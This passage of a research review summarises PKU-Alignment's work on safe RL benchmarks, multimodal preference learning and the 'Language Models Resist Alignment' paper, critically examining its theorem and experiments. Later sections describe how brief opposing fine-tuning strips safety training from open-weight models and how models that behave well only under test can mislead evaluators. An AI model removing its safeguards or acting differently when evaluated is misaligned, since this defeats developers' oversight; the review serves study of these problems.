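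To check the code, Ji and colleagues also compared OmniSafe's ordinary algorithms with those in two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. OmniSafe's PPO earned the highest reward on four of six velocity tasks, but one of the other libraries was far ahead on the remaining two. The comparison therefore shows that OmniSafe's code works, but not that it is better than the other libraries.

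These results apply only partly to language models. The basic method carries over, since Safe RLHF is essentially PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. But a simulator computes the cost exactly, while Safe RLHF relies on a learned cost model that sometimes misjudges answers. A language model also starts out pre-trained and usually gets one score at the end of an answer, whereas a simulated robot gets a reward and a cost at every step. The algorithm that performs best on simulated ants may not be the best for a chatbot. The failures are probably more informative. If eight algorithms can miss a limit even when the cost is exact, developers should not assume that a language model meets its limit just because the training method has one.

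### Align-Anything

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, image, audio or video. In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to extend learning from preferences to all four. They collected prompts from 24 existing datasets, revised them with help from models such as GPT-4o, and gathered answers from 27 models. The resulting dataset has 200,000 items across eight tasks, including answering questions about a video and generating a sound from a description.

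Annotators, assisted by AI models, scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several scales. Three scales apply to every task: whether the answer follows the prompt, whether it obeys logical and physical rules, and how much information it contains. Other scales depend on the modality, such as whether the motion in a video looks natural. Annotators and models also wrote a critique of each answer and suggested how to improve it.

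The written feedback helps annotators agree on which answer is better. Ji and colleagues had ten annotators compare 100 pairs of answers from each task. When the annotators only picked the better answer, they agreed 73.2% of the time on text but just 58.7% on generated audio, where 50% would be chance. With written feedback, agreement rose to 74.1% on text and 64.3% on audio. The largest gain was on questions about images, from 62.5% to 70.5%. But higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. If annotators read the same critique before choosing, it could lead them to the same mistake.

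The training method, learning from language feedback, works as follows.

1. The researchers fine-tune a feedback model on the collected critiques, so that it can take a prompt and an answer and write a critique of its own.
2. The model they want to improve answers new prompts.
3. The feedback model criticises each answer.
4. The original model writes a second answer, using the critique.
5. The two answers become an item of preference data, with the revised one marked as better, and the researchers train the original model on many such items.

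For the last step, they used either PPO with a reward model or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. DPO adjusts the model to maximise the average of

log σ(β · log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β · log(π(l) / π₀(l)))

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The expression grows when w becomes more likely than it was before training, or l less likely. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

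Nobody checks that each revised answer is an improvement. In a separate test, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro compare revised answers with the originals. With the trained feedback model, the revised answers won between 56.9% and 67.2% of the time, depending on the task. If the judges were right, a substantial minority of the synthetic preference items have the worse answer marked as the better one. The feedback model is still necessary, because when the original model criticised itself, its revisions usually made the answer worse, winning only 33.4% to 47.5% of the time.

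Even with this noise, training on the revised answers worked better than training on human rankings. On a test of questions about images, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 90.0 before this training, 88.2 after DPO on the rankings, and 97.4 after DPO on the revised answers. The gains were smaller with sound. One model scored 6.61 before this training, 6.49 after PPO on the rankings, and 6.63 after PPO on the revised answers.

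Ji and colleagues summarise the results as an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary RLHF. This ratio becomes very large when ordinary RLHF barely improves the score. On a video test with scores of about 3, ordinary RLHF gained 0.02 and the new method gained 0.28, which is 14 times as much but still a modest improvement. The scores themselves are a better guide, and by that measure the method helped in every test, often by a little.

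The researchers also found that even feedback models trained on a quarter of the critiques led to better results than the rankings did. They conclude that a few critiques are more useful than many rankings. This is true per item, but writing a critique takes much longer than marking a ranking, so it may not be true per hour of work.

### Testing models that handle everything

Ji and colleagues also built a set of tests called eval-anything. One part has 164 questions that require text, vision and sound together. In one question, a picture shows a frightened person and the audio contains a barking dog, so a model needs both to explain the fear. GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10 against responses from ten people. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepted all three kinds of input, scored 6.11. GPT-4o scored 3.87, at least partly because the researchers left out the inputs it could not accept.

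The other part tests what a model produces. Twenty-five people voted on which combination of text, images and sound would best suit each request, and a model earns more for choosing a popular combination. The overall score is

vote share × sum over pairs of modalities of (average quality of the two × how well they fit together)

GPT-4o's vote share of 0.266 and sum of 14.9 multiply to 3.96. Llama 3.1 8B, a small text-only model, scored 3.08, slightly above Gemini 1.5 Pro's 3.05. This was possible because all the models used the same outside programs to make images and sound. Gemini's text, images and sound each scored higher for following instructions, but Llama's scored higher for how well the text fitted with the images and the sound. The scores for fit came from a trained judge model whose judgments matched people's only 66.4% of the time, so small differences in the final ranking mean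 little.

No open model in 2024 could both accept and produce every modality, so Ji and colleagues trained five separate models on different tasks, a limitation they acknowledge. They showed that one method works on several kinds of model, but not that a single model can learn people's preferences across all modalities at once.

Two projects from 2025 continued this work. InterMT, released in May, is a preference dataset for multi-turn conversations that mix text and images. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later selected the paper as a spotlight, placing it in the top 2.6%. Generative RLHF-V uses a reward model that reasons in words before it scores an answer, making written criticism part of the scoring.

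### How much others use the work

In July 2026, PKU-Alignment's page on the code-sharing site GitHub showed about 1,100 stars for OmniSafe, 571 for Safety-Gymnasium and 1,600 for Safe RLHF. Users had made 159 copies of OmniSafe to modify or build on. Stars are much like bookmarks, and people seldom remove them when they stop using a project, so star counts reflect accumulated interest rather than current use.

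Download counts are even harder to interpret. An undated listing by PKU-Alignment on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows 157,000 downloads for the main PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, 40 for the version with a single overall preference, and 21 for the version with just the question-answer pairs. Automated scripts may account for much of that gap, since a program that fetches the data each time it runs can add thousands of downloads without adding a user.

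The survey's influence is easier to see in other researchers' work. *Strong and weak alignment* and *AI Safety in Generative AI* both use its four aims as a reference point, even where they favour a different approach. In March 2024, the group announced that NIST, the US standards institute, had "recognized" the survey, but the announcement does not establish that a NIST publication cites the survey or that NIST adopted its framework.

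The best evidence that people use the group's data and models is the research that relies on them, such as the experiments by Chen, Huang and colleagues. This research shows that outsiders found them good enough to build on, but not whether any company used them to make a released model safer.

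## The claim that language models resist alignment

In PKU-Alignment's prize-winning paper, *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the effects of alignment fine-tuning are less durable than they appear and easily reversed. "Resist" describes only how a model's behaviour responds to training, and does not imply that the model has intentions or knows it is being trained.

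Other researchers had found that a little further training can make a safety-trained model unsafe again, sometimes even when the new data is harmless. Ji and colleagues propose a cause they call elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training. They divide elasticity into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. With rebound, the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it reverts when someone trains it in the opposite direction. They use the term inverse alignment for returning an aligned model to its earlier behaviour by training it on far less data than the alignment took.

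### The argument from compression

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The same probabilities can serve to compress text, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal length of the compressed text, in bits, is

sum over tokens of −log₂ p(token | preceding text)

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Pre-training minimises the sum of these bits, so learning to predict text is equivalent to learning to compress it.

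A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly. Ji and colleagues picture the training text as a branching tree of possible sequences, and assume that a model can learn the tree only down to a certain depth, which is greater for larger models. All of the training data shares this one tree, and each dataset counts in proportion to its size. To compare how well the model fits different datasets, they define

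normalised compression rate = compressed length / original length − log M

where M is the number of sequences in the dataset's tree after they cut it off at that depth. A lower rate means a better fit.

Now suppose that someone adds a small new dataset. Let k be the size of the pre-training data divided by the size of the alignment data. The main theorem states that when k is very large and the new dataset is very small,

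change in rate on alignment data ≈ −k × change in rate on pre-training data

up to a constant factor. The fit to the alignment data gets worse, while the fit to the pre-training data gets slightly better. If there is 10,000 times as much pre-training data, the fit to the alignment data changes roughly 10,000 times as much.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair applies the same force to both, but the softer spring stretches further. If one spring is 10,000 times as stiff as the other, it stretches a ten-thousandth as far. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so the small alignment dataset is the soft spring.

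The theorem explains less about real models than this picture suggests. It assumes that the model trains on all the data jointly, but developers pre-train a model first and fine-tune it afterwards, which gives the latest data much more influence than its share of the total. In joint training, an alignment set that made up a ten-thousandth of the data would hardly affect the model. In the proof, the change on the alignment data is only on the order of 1/k and the change on the pre-training data on the order of 1/k², or about one ten-thousandth and one hundred-millionth in the example. The first change is much larger than the second, but both are tiny, whereas the experiments found large changes.

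The theorem also assumes that sequence probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common sequences and many rare ones, which is a reasonable approximation for text. Its assumption that the three datasets are unrelated is more doubtful, and the direction of the result depends on that assumption. To show that the fit to the pre-training data improves, the proof drops a term of the same order as the one it keeps. Restoring that term reverses both signs, so the new data worsens the fit to the pre-training data and slightly improves the fit to the alignment data.

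The version of the theorem on the paper's project page avoids this problem. It assumes that the pre-training data already contains some text like the alignment data and some like the new data. For example, if a corpus has equal amounts of polite and rude conversation, alignment adds polite examples, and the rude examples in the new dataset move the mixture back towards the original balance. The stated direction is correct in this case, though the theorem still describes joint training.

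### Measuring resistance

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets: Alpaca, which teaches models to follow instructions; TruthfulQA, whose questions often draw common falsehoods; and the group's own BeaverTails. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, after each third of the data, and had these checkpoints answer new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones ("forward") and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones ("inverse"), and compared the training loss, which is high when a model predicts the text badly.

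The inverse direction had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. With Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the loss between the first two checkpoints was 0.1589 going back and 0.2018 going forward. But on TruthfulQA, the same model's loss between the second and third checkpoints was 0.1719 going back and 0.1721 going forward. The researchers don't report how much the losses vary between runs, so a gap that small could easily be chance. The consistent result across comparisons is better evidence than any single gap, although the comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same checkpoints.

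Lower loss may also just reflect easier text, because the two directions use different target answers. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers than later ones, any model would find the earlier checkpoints' answers easier to learn. Measuring a third model's loss on both sets of answers would help test this. Ji and colleagues partly address the problem with a second measure, KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign and does not rise just because text is unpredictable. For the first two checkpoints of Llama2-7B, it was 0.4568 for forward training and 0.2796 for inverse training. But both checkpoints were already partly fine-tuned, so these tests do not directly measure a pull towards the pre-trained model.

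### Measuring rebound

To test rebound, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. In one task, the models continued IMDb film reviews, and a classifier counted how many continuations were favourable. In the other, they answered questions from BeaverTails after training on its safe and then unsafe answers, and the cost model from Safe RLHF scored their responses.

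Models given more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster after a little negative training and ended up lower. The decline later slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast decline to rebound and the slower decline to resistance, because by then the model is close to its pre-trained behaviour. They found the same pattern with four other training methods, including PPO and DPO, and when they trained on negative examples before positive ones.

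Another measurement is better evidence that models return to their pre-trained state. The researchers counted how many unsafe examples it took to bring a safety-trained model's output probabilities back to within a small, fixed distance of the original's. For Llama2-7B, the number was 961 after 1,000 safe examples and 729 after 10,000. For Gemma-2B, it fell from 923 to 598. Ten times as much safety training made the change easier to reverse. Inverse alignment means undoing training with far less data than the training used, so the 729 examples Llama needed after 10,000 qualify, but the 961 it needed after 1,000 hardly do.

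Rebound also grew with model size and the amount of pre-training. Among Qwen models with 0.5 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first. Among versions of TinyLlama pre-trained on 2.0 to 3.0 trillion tokens, those with more pre-training also fell faster at first. Most of these models are very small by the standards of 2026. Ji and colleagues observed elasticity in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, but only on the film reviews.

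These patterns may have a simpler explanation. Training on favourable film reviews also teaches a model what film reviews are like, which could make unfavourable ones easier to learn. Larger models and models with more pre-training tend to learn faster from any data, so they might pick up the negative examples faster too. When TinyLlama had been pre-trained on 0.1 trillion tokens, its output barely changed as the researchers added negative examples. They interpret this as almost no resistance, but such a lightly trained model may instead have learned little from the examples.

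Ji and colleagues discuss a version of this objection in their reply to a reviewer who raised transfer learning, the use of knowledge from one task to learn another. They argue that transfer learning offers no concrete tools to explain elasticity, and that positive and negative examples teach conflicting behaviour. They also point to the resistance experiment, where transfer learning should make the second checkpoint learn the third's answers more easily than the first checkpoint does, because the second has already seen more of the data. They write that the Alpaca results do not support this.

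Seven of the nine comparisons in their own figures fit transfer learning. On Alpaca, the second checkpoint had the higher loss for two of the three models, as they argue. It had the lower loss for the third, and for all three models on TruthfulQA and BeaverTails. This does not rule out elasticity, since both effects could be present, but the reply does not refute the objection.

### Later tests and other explanations

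*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that a return to pre-trained behaviour is not inevitable. The study further fine-tuned models whose pre-training data had been chosen to influence their later alignment, using harmless data meant to improve their abilities. The models broadly kept the level of alignment they had at the end of their earlier fine-tuning, and showed no sign of elasticity in this set-up even after training on a substantial number of tokens.

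This result counts against the broad claim that any further fine-tuning tends to pull a model back. It doesn't contradict the rebound experiments, which used data chosen to oppose the earlier training. Adding coding skills to a model is different from deliberately training it to give unsafe answers.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether a model keeps traces of its earlier training after its behaviour has been reversed. The experiment trained Gemma-2-2B in one direction for up to 1,024 steps, then reversed the training until the model's behaviour scored the same as at the start. The models still assigned different probabilities to the original training text, depending on how much of it they had seen. Those with more of the original training also relearned the behaviour faster.

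The paper's explanation is that each stage of training leaves an imprint that can survive a change in behaviour. It describes its results as compatible with elasticity, but elasticity is a pull towards pre-training and cannot by itself explain why these imprints remain. Because the imprints can survive, a model that has lost its safe behaviour may be easier to make safe than one that never had it.

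More alignment training can also make a model harder to change. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to encourage beneficial traits, then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. It got worse on health questions, but it declined much less on broader alignment tests than a model without the reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with rebound, although rebound concerns how fast the targeted behaviour changes, and the main benefit here was that the damage spread less to other behaviour. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. Their comparison also cannot show whether training for beneficial traits mattered, since ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

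### Remedies and open models

Ji and colleagues suggest making the datasets for different alignment goals as similar in size as possible, so that later training does not disturb what the model learned from the smaller ones. They also propose using their theorem to calculate how much data each goal needs. They acknowledge that this is hard in practice because real datasets mix many features and do not divide neatly into the independent sets that the theory requires.

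Even if developers balance alignment goals against one another, the data for all of them is still tiny beside the pre-training data, and nobody could write trillions of tokens of alignment examples by hand. Adding material about good behaviour to pre-training, as in *Alignment Pretraining*, addresses the imbalance more directly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) instead looks at individual examples in later fine-tuning. It extends the idea of elasticity by hypothesising that the examples most at odds with an aligned model's predictions contribute most to its return to earlier behaviour, and proposes selecting training data accordingly. This could help a developer who controls the later training, but it would not stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

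That limitation matters most for open models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough computing power can train it further, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Ji and colleagues warn that if inverse alignment becomes practical, getting round the safeguards of open models will become much easier. If a small amount of opposite training makes a model unsafe, the danger is the same whether the cause is elasticity, as they propose, or fast learning. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore needs to consider what the model could do after further training, as well as how it behaves on release.

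Safeguards designed to survive further training are hard to assess. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) examined several and found that tests can easily make them look more durable than they are. The paper recommends limiting each claim of durability to a specific, well-defined threat. A safeguard that withstands one kind of fine-tuning may fail against another that its designers did not try.

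### Whether alignment carries over to new situations

Alignment can also fail without further training if a model behaves well only in situations like those it was trained on. This problem is separate from elasticity, because a model might behave well in new situations and still lose that behaviour after fine-tuning, or keep a narrow behaviour through a lot of later training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this. Training directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved the model's score on that test, but not on separate automated audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Training carried over better when it used material very unlike the tests: documents about the principles Claude should follow, stories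 about AI systems behaving admirably, and conversations in which Claude advised someone facing an ethical dilemma. The most effective training taught the model to explain why some actions are better than others.

The timing of such material also matters. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pre-training and alignment fine-tuning in which they trained models on documents about the models' intended behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This is a reason to doubt that pre-training and a small set of examples together determine a model's behaviour.

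A model that behaves well only under test conditions can mislead its evaluators. *AI Deception*, a 2025 survey by PKU-Alignment, reviews research on AI systems that lead people to false beliefs, including why this behaviour arises and how developers might detect and reduce it. Elasticity is not a form of deception, and the rebound experiments measured how models changed under training without testing whether any model was hiding what it would do.
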